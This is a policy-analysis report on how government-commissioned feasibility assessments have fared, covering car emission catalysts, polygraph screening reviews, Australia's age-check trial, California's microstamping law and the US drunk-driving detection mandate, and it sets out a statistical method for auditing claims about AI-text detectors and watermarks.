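That reasoning is persuasive for a one-year delay, but it gives little support to the much longer delay that followed. Leventhal wrote that the ruling should not encourage further extensions.

The court gave the EPA 60 days to reconsider rather than ordering a delay, and it suggested temporary limits as a compromise. Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges could assess the engineering. He would have required the EPA to let its critics challenge the method before deciding.

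### The Academy's second report and the delay

The National Academy of Sciences (1973) sent Congress a fuller report on 15 February, five days after the ruling. The Academy concluded, with much the same conditions as before, that four types of engine would pass the 1975 certification tests, including an ordinary engine with a catalyst, and that factories could build enough of them to meet demand. It was less confident about 1976, when a strict limit on nitrogen oxides would also apply. It warned that the system most likely to be ready in large numbers by then was the worst on price, fuel use and durability.

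The manufacturers still said that catalysts were not ready and predicted that fitting them to every car at once would halt production lines. Chrysler reported catalyst failure rates of up to 40% in its tests. Ruckelshaus examined these claims in a second decision on 11 April, which appears in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). He found that many of the "failed" catalysts still worked. Chrysler's own data showed one badly melted catalyst removing 70% of hydrocarbons and 90% of carbon monoxide.

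This time the EPA showed the manufacturers its method in advance and changed many of the features they disputed. It also ran a quarter of a million calculations to allow for variation between cars and tests. With 95% confidence, it predicted that cars making up at least 66% of industry sales could pass. The figure was 93% for General Motors, 55% for Ford, 26% for American Motors and International Harvester, and zero for Chrysler. A single answer for the whole industry would have hidden these differences. General Motors also had better road results than a year earlier. Of six cars from its latest fleet that had completed 50,000 miles, three met the limits and two came close.

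Ruckelshaus granted the delay anyway, mainly because of the risk to production. He would have discounted the car makers' warnings, since they wanted a delay, but two suppliers of catalyst parts gave similar warnings. The suppliers stood to lose sales from a delay, so he gave their evidence more weight. His temporary limits would in practice require catalysts on all new passenger cars in California, about a tenth of the national market. This was meant to let companies learn to make catalysts on a smaller scale.

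| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled cars | 8.7 | 87 |
| 1974 national limit | 3.0 | 28 |
| Temporary 1975 limit, most states | 1.5 | 15 |
| Temporary 1975 limit, California | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Original 1975 limit | 0.41 | 3.4 |

Although the Academy's report said the technology would work, Ruckelshaus argued that it did not rule out this delay. He said the Academy had not excluded the possibility that many models would fail, and had not considered the court's balance of risks when it judged feasibility. He also pointed out that most of the committee thought a one-year delay would be "prudent". His reading was defensible, but it shows that even a legal condition tied to an expert finding can leave a regulator considerable room to interpret that finding.

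### When cars met the limits, and at what cost

The first catalytic converters appeared in 1975, together with unleaded gasoline, according to the EPA timeline *Milestones In Auto Emissions Control*. But in 1974 Congress had already postponed the full limits to 1978 at the industry's request. In 1977 it postponed them again, to 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, and relaxed the nitrogen oxides limit from 0.4 grams per mile to 1 gram. According to the timeline, new cars first met the amended standards in 1981. *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, by the trade association MECA, gives 1983 instead of 1981 as the deadline for carbon monoxide.

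Congress removed the original deadline before anyone could miss it, so the delay of at least five years does not prove that the manufacturers were right about 1975. Some companies had already met the limits in tests. The EPA found that every Honda it tested passed "with ease", and the maker of Mazda cars had succeeded with a rotary engine. These results showed that the limits were technically possible, but because of the delays, we don't know whether the whole American industry could have converted its factories in time.

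Cost forecasts are a little easier to check. A later study for the California Air Resources Board examined 1975 and 1979 to 1981, when tighter limits required expensive new equipment. It reports that car makers typically opposed emission rules by predicting high costs, technical failure or wider economic harm, but that in most cases regulators phased in the rules or the effect on vehicle costs proved modest. The rules had only a minor effect on total new-car sales. Earlier analyses cited in the study found no detectable effect of emission or safety rules on car prices over several decades.

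This is limited evidence against the more alarming forecasts. The board regulates car emissions, so it had an interest in the answer. Manufacturers may have absorbed some costs instead of raising prices. Most importantly, the companies had several extra years to comply, so the eventual cost does not show what meeting the original deadline would have cost.

### The 1983 review of lie detectors

A polygraph, or lie detector, records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while a person answers questions. An examiner compares the reactions to different questions and infers whether the person is lying, but a truthful person who is afraid of the test can have similar reactions.

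In 1983, the Reagan administration moved to let federal agencies give polygraph tests to far more employees with access to secrets. A House committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science and technology, whether the tests worked. OTA's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) appeared nine months later.

The OTA's answer on lie detectors depended on what they were used for. For investigations of specific crimes, it found ten field studies of acceptable quality. On average, examiners correctly identified 86% of guilty people but wrongly judged 19% of innocent people to be lying. That false positive rate ranged from zero to 75% across the studies. The tests did better than chance, but their accuracy varied too much to describe with a single figure.

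Screening employees differs from investigating a known crime because there is no specific act to ask about and very few of the people tested are guilty. The OTA found only four relevant studies, all with serious weaknesses, and concluded that the evidence did not establish that screening worked. It also pointed out that if one employee in 1,000 were guilty, a test that was right 95% of the time would fail about 50 innocent people for each guilty one.

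In 1988, Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which generally stopped employers from using polygraphs to screen job applicants. The law exempted federal and other government employers, so it did not affect the government screening that the OTA had examined. It also let the federal government test many contractors who worked on nuclear weapons or had access to secrets.

Government polygraph screening later spread. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) describes how the department, which runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories, began screening about 800 people in March 1999. Intelligence had suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets. That autumn Congress ordered the department to extend the programme to 13,000 people, and it expanded the programme again the next year.

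### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Scientists at the laboratories objected, and the Department of Energy paid for a new review. It began in January 2001 and cost $860,000, according to *National Academy of Sciences Polygraph Review*, a page on the campaign site AntiPolygraph.org. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), drew on 57 studies, all of which tested people about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. The council concluded that such tests could tell lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection", and that screening was almost certainly less accurate.

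To show what this meant for a security agency, the council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. It gave the polygraph an accuracy score of 0.90, higher than the research justified, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The agency could choose a threshold that caught most of the spies or one that spared most of the loyal employees.

| | Set to catch most spies | Set to limit false accusations |
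|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the first setting, only about 0.5% of the people who fail are spies, as the base-rate formula predicts. The second setting raises that share to about 5% and has an overall accuracy above 99.5%, but most of the spies keep their access to secrets.

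Doctors also use imperfect screening tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The National Research Council found no such follow-up for the polygraph and advised agencies that kept screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. It accepted that polygraph tests might deter spies or prompt confessions because people believe they work. But it warned that officials who shared this belief might relax other precautions.

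The Department of Energy at first proposed to keep its lie-detector programme. Senators from both parties objected, and in October 2006 the department stopped routinely screening people it had no specific reason to test, though it kept some random tests. It estimated that it would test 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2006–07, down from more than 20,000 under an earlier plan. Other agencies did not follow. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports that the Pentagon increased its screening in 2008 and planned to give troops in Afghanistan hand-held lie detectors. Stephen Fienberg, who had led the review, called that plan "a mockery of what we advocated".

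### How the assessments score

These assessments can be compared on five criteria: whether each one arrived in time, whether its authors were independent, whether they could see the evidence, whether their conclusion was accurate, and whether it changed policy.

| | Academy on cars, 1972–73 | OTA on polygraphs, 1983 | Research Council on polygraphs, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Mixed: the fuller report followed the first refusal | Mixed: in time for Congress, after the White House had acted | Mixed: after screening began, before the 2006 rule |
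| Independence | Good | Good | Good |
| Access to evidence | Good on test cars, poor on everyday driving | Mixed: no classified research | Mixed: no classified research |
| Accuracy | Good for 1972, partly untested for 1975 | Good | Probably good |
| Effect on policy | Strong, but did not prevent a delay | Weak on government screening | Strong at one department |

The National Academy of Sciences was independent but still relied on the car industry for evidence. It acknowledged that most of its results on test cars came from a questionnaire sent to manufacturers in July 1972 or from visits by its experts. It had no data on how emission controls aged in customers' hands, so it recommended inspecting cars in use. The department that paid for the polygraph review also ran the programme under examination, but the review's critical verdict suggests that the funding did not sway the result.

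The Academy's first report is the easiest to judge, because the 1972 test results support its finding that the technology was not yet available. The later forecast for 1975 was at least partly right, since companies began mass-producing catalysts that year, though under looser limits. The Academy's doubts about 1976 also look sound, because Congress later relaxed the nitrogen oxides limit.

No comparable event tested the polygraph reviews. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) mainly claimed that evidence for screening was missing, and the Research Council found much the same gap 20 years later. Their agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, because both reviews relied on weak research. The CIA told the OTA that classified studies supported its use of polygraphs, but the OTA did not review them. The Research Council likewise received no classified research on how spies might beat the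 test. Secret evidence could therefore change either verdict, but outsiders have no good reason to accept an agency's claim while it withholds the evidence.

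## How have recent government-commissioned assessments turned out?

In August 2025, a trial for the Australian government concluded that age checks "can be done". A ban on social media accounts for under-16s began that December, but three months later 42% of under-16s still had one. Also in 2025, California's Department of Justice found that pistols can stamp identifying marks on the cartridges they fire, 18 years after the state first passed a law requiring this. The US road safety regulator missed a November 2024 deadline for a rule on technology that stops drunk drivers, and in February 2026 it gave no new date.

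### What the Australian trial tested

Australia's Parliament passed the ban in November 2024. The law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts and lets them choose how. To find out whether suitable methods existed, the government commissioned a trial from the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that certifies age-check products. Working with the software-testing firm KJR, it examined more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, according to Biometric Update's *Australia releases Age Assurance Technology Trial final report*. As with the European Commission's three studies on marking AI content, the results came too late to influence whether the law passed, but platforms still had three months to use them before the ban took effect.

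The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* (2025) sorts the products by method:

- Age verification finds a date of birth in a document or official record and confirms that it belongs to the user.
- Age estimation guesses a person's age from a face, a voice or hand movements.
- Age inference works from other facts about a person, such as their online behaviour.
- Parental controls and parental consent rely on an adult to set limits or give permission.

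Some vendors combined methods, such as asking for a document when a face scan was inconclusive. About 1,250 to 1,300 people took part in tests at 11 schools across five states and territories, and mystery shoppers also tried the products. The team interviewed vendors and compared their product descriptions with the test results. It did not rank the products or test them all in the same way.

The main report concludes that age checks can be done "privately, efficiently and effectively" and that no substantial technological limitation prevents them. It leaves policymakers to decide how accurate a check must be, so "effectively" does not refer to any specific error rate. "Privately" also needs qualifying, because the team found some vendors building tools that would let police or regulators retrace how a person had proved their age.

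### Error rates near the age limit

The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D*, which covers age estimation, contains the figures that matter most for the ban. The table shows the average rate at which six face-scanning products judged people to be 16 or over.

| True age | Under 13 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged 16 or over | 25% | 38% | 59% | 73% | 86% | 91% | 98% |

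A platform that relied on such a scan would let in nearly three-quarters of 15-year-olds and turn away about one 16-year-old in seven. The team left two other products out of the average because they performed so badly, so the average for all eight would be worse. In the same volume, the shares of 16- and 17-year-olds wrongly rejected are 8.5% and 2.6% in the text but 13.9% and 8.7% in the table.

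The Age Check Certification Scheme calls it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect age estimation to enforce an exact limit. It recommends a buffer, where the platform admits only people who look a few years over 16 and asks those closer to the limit for other evidence. According to the trial, wrong admissions become negligible at an estimated age of about 19 or 20.

The trial's own data suggest otherwise. The errors for 15-year-olds had a standard deviation of 2.9 years. If they follow a bell curve, a pass rate of 73% implies that the software's average age estimate for 15-year-olds was about 17.8. It would then estimate about a third of them to be 19 or older, and nearly a quarter to be 20 or older. The best products would do better than this average, but the trial published no ranking that would let a platform identify them.

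Checks based on a date of birth were much more accurate, giving the right answer about 97% of the time in the mystery-shopper tests. But they are hardest to use for people close to the age limit, because teenagers are less likely than adults to have official identity documents. The Age Check Certification Scheme accepts that verifying a child's exact age may require access to school or health records.

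### The critics and the replies

Doubts about the headline finding arose before the final report. In June 2025 the head of the trial said that no product worked every time but that software could enforce the ban, according to Reuters' *Teen social media ban clears first hurdle in Australia* (2025). That same week, RNZ's *Six months out from social media ban* (2025) carried a report that face scans had placed students within 18 months of their true age only 85% of the time. The scans had repeatedly mistaken children as young as 15 for people in their twenties or thirties, which Andrew Hammond of KJR called "definitely a problem".

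John Pane, the chair of a digital rights group, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August over the preliminary report and its press release. His group said the evidence contradicted some of the claims (Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released*). After the final report, the media researcher Justine Humphry said the variation in accuracy was "concerning" so close to the start of the ban. The communications minister, Anika Wells, replied that there was no one-size-fits-all solution but "many effective options" (Dawn's *Australian report raises concerns over age-verification software ahead of teen social ban*).

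Wells's reply is fair to the trial as a whole, because the headline covers document checks as well as face scans. But few readers of that headline would guess that the average face scan let in most 15-year-olds, and the ban depends on telling 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds.

Critics also disputed the finding that the products worked about equally well for different groups. The average error was 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin and 3.01 years for people with the darkest, about 18% higher. The trial team accepted this gap under the "four-fifths rule", an American guideline on discrimination, which it interpreted as allowing errors up to 25% above the average. An average error in years doesn't show how many children in each group a scan would wrongly admit, which the team suggested examining next.

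The Guardian's analysis of the trial data found the software less accurate for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. The main report says there was no substantial difference for Indigenous Australians, but the volume on age estimation says the samples for such groups were inadequate. Finding no difference in such small samples is weak evidence that none exists.

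The contractor was independent of the government but not of the age-check industry, whose products it certifies. One of its 12 main findings was that the field had a strong basis for certification. The main report also says the AI researcher Toby Walsh independently validated the approach and the testing. But the statement it prints from him assesses only the proposal, which he said "looks set to deliver high quality results".

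Another objection is that the trial left out circumvention. Colm Gannon, who heads the Australian branch of a charity for missing and exploited children and advised on the trial, said that whenever the subject came up, "we kept on being told" it was not included. Biometric Update's *Accuracy minimums for age checks could bring Big Social in line* quotes him and also says it was not included. The testers examined spoofing, such as showing a camera a false face, but not how teenagers might avoid a check on a real platform.

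### What happened after the ban began

The ban took effect on 10 December 2025. By mid-December, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, and by early March they had blocked at least 300,000 more, according to *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) by eSafety, the regulator that enforces the ban. eSafety notes that one child may have several accounts, so these totals don't show how many children lost access.

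Surveys are a better guide. In early 2026, eSafety asked 898 parents about their children's accounts. The share who said their child had at least one fell from 49.7% before the ban to 31.3% after it. But parents had to answer from memory about the period before the ban, and some may not know about every account. eSafety's *Early days Early Insights* (2026) avoids relying on memory by surveying children and parents shortly before the ban and again three months later. In that study, which follows more than 4,000 children and families, the share of under-16s with an account fell only from 52.4% to 42.1%. The University of Newcastle's *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026) reports "very little change" in how much adolescents used social media over the same period.

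These results are weak evidence about the products in the trial, because many platforms had not used them. Two-thirds of the parents whose child still had an account said the platform had not yet asked the child to verify their age. In the Newcastle study, the most common check was simply asking users their age.

KJR then tested the platforms themselves. Its staff opened 50 accounts on nine of the ten platforms eSafety was focusing on, each time giving an age of 16, and none of the nine asked for proof of age (The Next Web's *Australia’s under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check*). Only Kick, an Australian livestreaming service, refused to open an account without it. Meta objected that, under eSafety's guidance, platforms should demand proof when a user's behaviour suggests that they are underage or when someone reports the account. The objection is partly fair, since a new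 account gives a platform little behaviour to judge. But this approach also lets a 13-year-old who lies about their age open an account and keep it until the platform notices.

Some platforms that scanned faces let users try again until they passed. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, said one had allowed an average of 24 attempts a day before it changed its practice, FBC News reported. In the trial, a 13-year-old had a 38% chance of passing a single scan. Five independent attempts would raise that chance to 91%. Scans of the same face aren't fully independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a change of lighting or angle could still be enough to pass.

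The vendors' trade association argues that "the issue is not capability, it is application" (Reuters' *Australian social media ban marred by weak platform checks, tech providers say* (2026)). Vendors have an obvious interest in saying so, but they are right that a check can't fail if platforms don't run it. That doesn't prove the checks would succeed if platforms used them. Judging by the trial's figures, face scans alone would not keep most 15-year-olds out, and nobody has yet tested scans backed by documents across a whole country.

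The government has blamed the companies. In June 2026 it announced plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and to let eSafety demand evidence from age-check vendors as well as platforms (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). In October it was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (Hutchinson, 2026). A court would have to decide which steps were reasonable, and eSafety expects it to consider technological feasibility. Both sides could then use the trial as evidence, with the government citing its headline finding and the platforms its error table.

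### California's microstamping law

Microstamping puts a tiny code on a pistol's firing pin, which stamps the code on each cartridge case when the gun fires. Police who find a cartridge case at a crime scene could then identify the gun without having it. California passed a law in 2007 that required this of new pistol models, but only once the state's Department of Justice certified that more than one manufacturer could use the technology free of patent restrictions.

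The California Department of Justice issued its microstamping certificate in May 2013. The certificate settled who could legally use the technology but did not establish whether the marks were legible or whether anyone sold the parts. In the years that followed, no manufacturer introduced a microstamping pistol to the Californian market. Ofcom's feasibility study left a similar gap on encrypted messages.

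Two gun-industry groups, including the National Shooting Sports Foundation, challenged the 2007 law in court. The law required the code in at least two places inside the pistol, and the groups argued that no manufacturer could make this work. They relied on a maxim in California's Civil Code, "The law never requires impossibilities." In *National Shooting Sports Foundation v. State of California* (2018), the state supreme court ruled against them without deciding whether compliance was possible. It held that judges can use the maxim to interpret a law, and occasionally to excuse someone who can't comply, but not to strike the law down. Gun makers therefore had to take their feasibility claim back to the legislature.

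Legislators later required microstamping in only one place. They also put pressure on manufacturers by requiring the department to remove three older pistols that lack certain safety features whenever it adds a new semiautomatic pistol to the state's list of approved handguns (California Senate's *SB 452 analysis*). In 2023, SB 452 changed the duty to depend on findings about whether microstamping is technologically viable and whether the parts or pistols are commercially available.

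The California Department of Justice made its first microstamping finding on 18 July 2025, according to its *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping*. Its report says engraved firing pins can leave a legible code "with regularity, including after sustained or repeat firing". *California Finds Microstamping Viable*, by the advocacy group Smoking Gun, contrasts this with the gun industry's repeated claim that the technology is not "ready for prime time".

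New Jersey reached the same conclusion in its test. Examiners fired 50 shots, inspected ten of the spent cases and found identifiable information on all ten (Smoking Gun's *New Jersey AG Finds Microstamping Viable*). This shows that microstamping can work, but not how reliably. If just over a quarter of all shots left no readable code, all ten cases in a sample would still be readable about 5% of the time.

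The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been more sceptical. Pew Pew Tactical, a site for gun owners, says that NIST and California drew opposite conclusions from much of the same data. Part of the disagreement may be about the threat model. CAT Outdoors' *A Sharpening Stone Defeats the Tech California Wants on Every New Pistol* stresses that an owner can grind the code off. The test in SB 452 is only whether the part produces marks once installed in a gun (FindLaw has the text). A technique could therefore pass that test and fail against a careful criminal, though it might still help police because not every criminal is careful.

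The finding on commercial availability is due by 1 July 2027. If it is positive, dealers may not sell semiautomatic pistols made or delivered to them from 2028 unless the pistols have a microstamping certificate. Gun makers who oppose the law have little reason to sell microstamping parts before the finding, so a negative result might show only that they chose not to sell them.

### The American drunk-driving mandate

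Under Congress's 2021 mandate, car makers have to install detection technology only after the regulator, NHTSA, issues a rule. NHTSA must first judge that the rule would be practicable and objective, as the law requires of all vehicle safety standards. The rule was due on 15 November 2024. The deadline can be extended, to November 2027 at the latest, only if no standard can yet meet those requirements.

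NHTSA formally asked the public for information in January 2024, only ten months before the deadline, and received more than 3,000 comments. Its reports to Congress are supposed to be yearly, but the one after December 2024 came 14 months later, in February 2026. In that report, NHTSA says that its findings have not changed materially, and it gives no date in the section on the expected timetable, which each report must include.

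Part of the delay is circular. Before NHTSA can write a rule, it needs a test that manufacturers can use to check in advance whether a car will pass. It has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but it can't finish the test without production cars that have built-in alcohol sensors, and none exist. Manufacturers have little reason to install sensors before they know what the rule will require.

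NHTSA's reviews found nothing on sale that meets the statute's requirements, although the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving says the technology "already exists today" (MADD's *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026)). NHTSA's caution about errors is reasonable. The agency cites an estimate of 127 million drunk-driving episodes a year, or about one car trip in 1,800. A system that caught 99.9% of drunk drivers and wrongly stopped 0.1% of sober ones would correctly stop about 127 million trips and wrongly stop about 227 million, so nearly two-thirds of the drivers it stopped would be sober.

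But those errors would have to be weighed against deaths in crashes involving a drunk driver, of which there were 12,429 in 2023. A system that only warned the driver or limited the car's speed could be allowed more false alarms than one that refused to start the car, because each would do less harm. NHTSA is still studying which response would be safest and has not decided how accurate the technology must be.

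Congress has kept up some pressure. In September 2025 two of the mandate's supporters urged NHTSA to carry it out (Dingell and Lujan's *Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act*), and in January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against cutting off money for the rule (Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan* (2026)). The 2021 mandate itself puts little pressure on car makers, who have no duty until NHTSA acts. If NHTSA misses the deadline, it has to explain why. By contrast, the strict exhaust limits in the Clean Air Act of 1970 would have applied automatically unless the government granted a delay.

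### How the three cases score

The table applies the five criteria used above for the reviews of car emissions and lie detectors. For California, it covers the 2025 finding.

| | Australian age checks | California microstamping | US drunk-driving technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Mixed: after the law passed, before the ban began | Good: more than two years before any duty | Poor: the rule and the 2026 report were late |
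| Independence | Mixed: the contractor certifies age-check products | Weak: the state assessed its own mandate | Mixed: the regulator develops sensors with a car-industry group |
| Access to evidence | Good on vendors' products, poor on platforms' systems | Mixed: test firings, but no pistols in general use | Mixed: prototypes, but no production cars |
| Accuracy | Mixed: accurate document checks exist, but face scans are weak near 16 | Not yet known outside tests | Probably good for 2026 |
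| Effect on policy | Strong: it informed the regulator's guidance | Strong: it allowed the next stage to begin | Strong: car makers have no duty yet |

NHTSA's score for accuracy covers only its statement that the technology isn't ready now. That is easier to get right than a forecast, and it doesn't show whether a rule will be possible by November 2027. A good score for California would require evidence from ordinary pistols after years of use, which nobody can collect until people own the pistols. In Australia, better evidence could come sooner if a platform ran document-backed checks on all its users and let outsiders measure how many under-16s still got through.

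## How can a feasibility claim be audited?

An audit turns a feasibility claim into a test that the technique could fail, runs that test under the conditions the law would create, and reports which uses the technique is good enough for. A technical team could do this in seven steps:

1. Rewrite the claim with every missing part filled in.
2. Decide which error rates the policy can tolerate before anyone sees a result.
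3. List the people who might try to defeat the technique, from careless users to well-funded attackers.
4. Test the technique on material that its developer has not seen, drawn from the setting where people will use it.
5. Pay independent testers to defeat it, and let them adapt as they learn.
6. Measure its cost, its coverage and its effects on different groups.
7. Give a graded verdict with conditions and an expiry date.

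Much of this has a precedent in forensic science. In 2016 PCAST, the US president's council of science advisers, set conditions for validating methods such as fingerprint comparison, including representative samples, an analysis plan fixed in advance, testers with no stake in the outcome, and several independent studies. It added that certificates and codes of ethics can't replace such tests.

### Completing the claim and setting limits

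The first step matters because a detector's error rate depends on what counts as "AI-written". Sellers of text detectors advertise false positive rates below 1%. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015 that AI models had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. The advertised rates could still be true of text written without any AI help. An earlier test, *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), found the opposite ranking. After extremely minor AI edits, GPTZero flagged 65% of human texts and Pangram 43%. A detection claim therefore has to name the product, its version and the kinds of AI help that count.

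An audit also has to fix the detection threshold before testing, because a vendor who can choose it after seeing the results can report almost any false positive rate. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces benchmark results for GLTR, an early open-source detector. GLTR flagged every human text at a threshold of 0.25, but only 0.05% of them at 0.95.

For the second step, the team needs a limit that reflects the harm of an error. PCAST wrote that a forensic method's false positive rate should certainly be below 5%, and perhaps much lower for some uses. But 5% is a statistical convention, and it would mean 50,000 false accusations for every million honest essays. A better way is to start from the number of wrongful flags that the policy can accept:

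highest tolerable false positive rate = acceptable wrongful flags ÷ innocent items tested

Legislators should choose the first number, because choosing it is a judgement about fairness. They should also set a minimum detection rate, since a detector that never flags anything would meet any limit on false positives.

### How many items a test needs

A detector that makes no mistakes in a test may still make them in use. Let *p* be its true false positive rate and *n* the number of human-written texts in the test. If the texts are independent of each other, the chance of seeing no mistakes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

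(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The approximation is called the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists use it when a side effect has not appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reported a "zero false positive rate" for Pangram and GPTZero after both correctly classified 200 human texts. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, or 15,000 false flags per million human texts. The texts also came from a public benchmark, so the developers may have seen them.

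To show that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one text in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 human-written texts and no mistakes. Each mistake raises the number required:

| Mistakes in the test | To show a rate below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 texts | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 | 105,000 |

The smallest test in each column can easily fail a good product. Suppose a detector's true rate is one in 20,000, half the limit in the last column. In 30,000 texts it would make 1.5 mistakes on average and have only a 22% chance of making none. A fair test of such a product must be larger and allow a few mistakes. The number of texts needed rises steeply as the true rate approaches the limit. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, calculates that if the true rate is 1%, a team needs about 29,800 observations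 to bring the expected upper bound down to 1.1%.

These numbers hold only if mistakes are independent, but mistakes often cluster. In one study of firearms examiners, one comparison in 66 produced a false match, and PCAST put the upper bound at one in 46. But as the legal scholar David Kaye notes, a few examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches. The average therefore overstated the error rate for most examiners and greatly understated it for those few. Errors on essays can cluster in the same way, because a detector that misjudges one student's style may flag everything that student writes. A sample of 3,000 essays from 100 students therefore provides much less evidence than one essay from each of 3,000 students.

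The rule of three also applies to each group separately. If a test includes 12,000 people but only 50 are dyslexic, finding no errors among those 50 shows only that the error rate for dyslexic writers is probably below 6%.

### Finding clean and fresh material

To measure false positives, a team needs items it knows are innocent, and these should resemble the items the law would cover. The pre-ChatGPT applications in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* met both conditions. But the researchers could not measure how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, because they did not know which later applicants had used AI.

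Old texts become less representative as topics and writing habits change, but recent texts from the internet may be AI-written. The detectors in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* flagged 9% to 15% of recent abstracts, and nobody knows how many of those flags were wrong. The safest new texts are those people write under supervision for the test. Collecting them costs more, and people may write differently in an exam room than at home, so a team could use both supervised and older texts and check whether the results agree.

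One test is not enough, even if its material is good. PCAST found two well-designed studies of fingerprint examiners. The false positive rate could have been as high as one in 306 in the first study and one in 18 in the second. A legislator who had seen only the first would have had a much more favourable view of the examiners' accuracy.

### Testing against people who adapt

An audit should report results separately for each kind of attacker, because a technique can succeed against one and fail against another.

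| Attacker | Resources | How to test |
|---|---|---|
| Careless user | Ordinary edits, with no wish to defeat the technique | Apply a fixed list of common changes |
| Motivated amateur | An hour and free tools | Offer volunteers a prize for succeeding |
| Skilled attacker | Weeks of work and many attempts | Hire specialists and let them see each result |
| Funded group | A large budget and perhaps inside knowledge | Give specialists full access to the system |

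Legislators have to decide which attackers the law is meant to stop. A label that shows where a picture came from may be useful even if it withstands only careless users, but scanning for abuse images has to work against people with strong reasons to hide.

Most existing tests of watermarks use fixed attacks. In PAN's 2026 *Text Watermarking* competition, teams submit software that marks political speeches. The organisers alter the marked texts and check whether each team's detector still finds the mark. JPEG Trust, a standards project for images, has a benchmark in which software hides 100 bits in a picture, and the organisers count how many bits the software misreads after a set of attacks. Such tests make products comparable, but developers who know the attacks can prepare for only those. Testers who can change their approach after each failure give better evidence of how a watermark would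 withstand a determined opponent.

### A proposal for auditing watermarks

*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) argues that companies can currently comply with marking laws symbolically, by adding weak marks that outsiders cannot check. It proposes three layers: technical requirements, independent audits and legal enforcement.

In the first layer, every provider would submit its watermark to a shared library of tests, and the results would be published in a register. NIST would certify the tests, and a faster-moving group of researchers and companies would maintain them. In the second layer, auditors would submit content to a provider's detector and record the results without seeing how the detector works. These audits would take place before release, at regular intervals and after any serious failure. The third layer would require certification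 for sensitive uses such as elections and education, with fines or restrictions for providers that failed or refused an audit.

The proposal includes a draft scorecard with marks from zero to five. To earn a five, a watermark would have to meet standards such as these:

- a false positive rate below 0.1% on human-made material
- fewer than 1% of marks missed under a stated threat model
- survival of at least 90% of paraphrasing tools
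- at least 95% detection after heavy image compression
- confirmation by at least two independent laboratories.

These targets are much more specific than "robust" or "reliable". But for most criteria, the scorecard defines only the top mark, so two auditors could disagree about whether a watermark deserves a two or a four. A legislature would still have to decide the minimum mark for each use.

To show the need for standards, Nemecek and colleagues ran a small test of SynthID-Text on answers to five prompts. The detector found the watermark in four of the five original answers but in none of the ten paraphrases and summaries. The test is weak evidence about the watermark and would fail the kind of audit the researchers recommend, because even the original answers scored very close to the threshold and the researchers included no human text to check whether the threshold was sensible.

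Nemecek and colleagues acknowledge that their system could slow down small firms and open-source developers, and that people who modify open models could bypass it entirely. The slowdown depends partly on who pays, and the possibility of bypass limits what any audit of providers can achieve.

### What NIST's test programmes offer

NIST already runs tests in which generators and detectors compete. In its 2024 pilot study, some teams built systems that summarised news articles, and others built detectors to tell those summaries from human ones. NIST tested the detectors on the generators' summaries over three rounds. Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025) report in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* that some detectors recognised the output of almost every generator, but some generators produced summaries that most detectors failed to recognise.

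A single accuracy figure can mislead because a detector may work well on some generators and fail on others. One detector ranked AI text above human text 99.7% of the time against seven of the generator submissions, but only 49.7% of the time against four others, which is no better than guessing. A vendor and a critic could each truthfully cite only the figure that supports their case.

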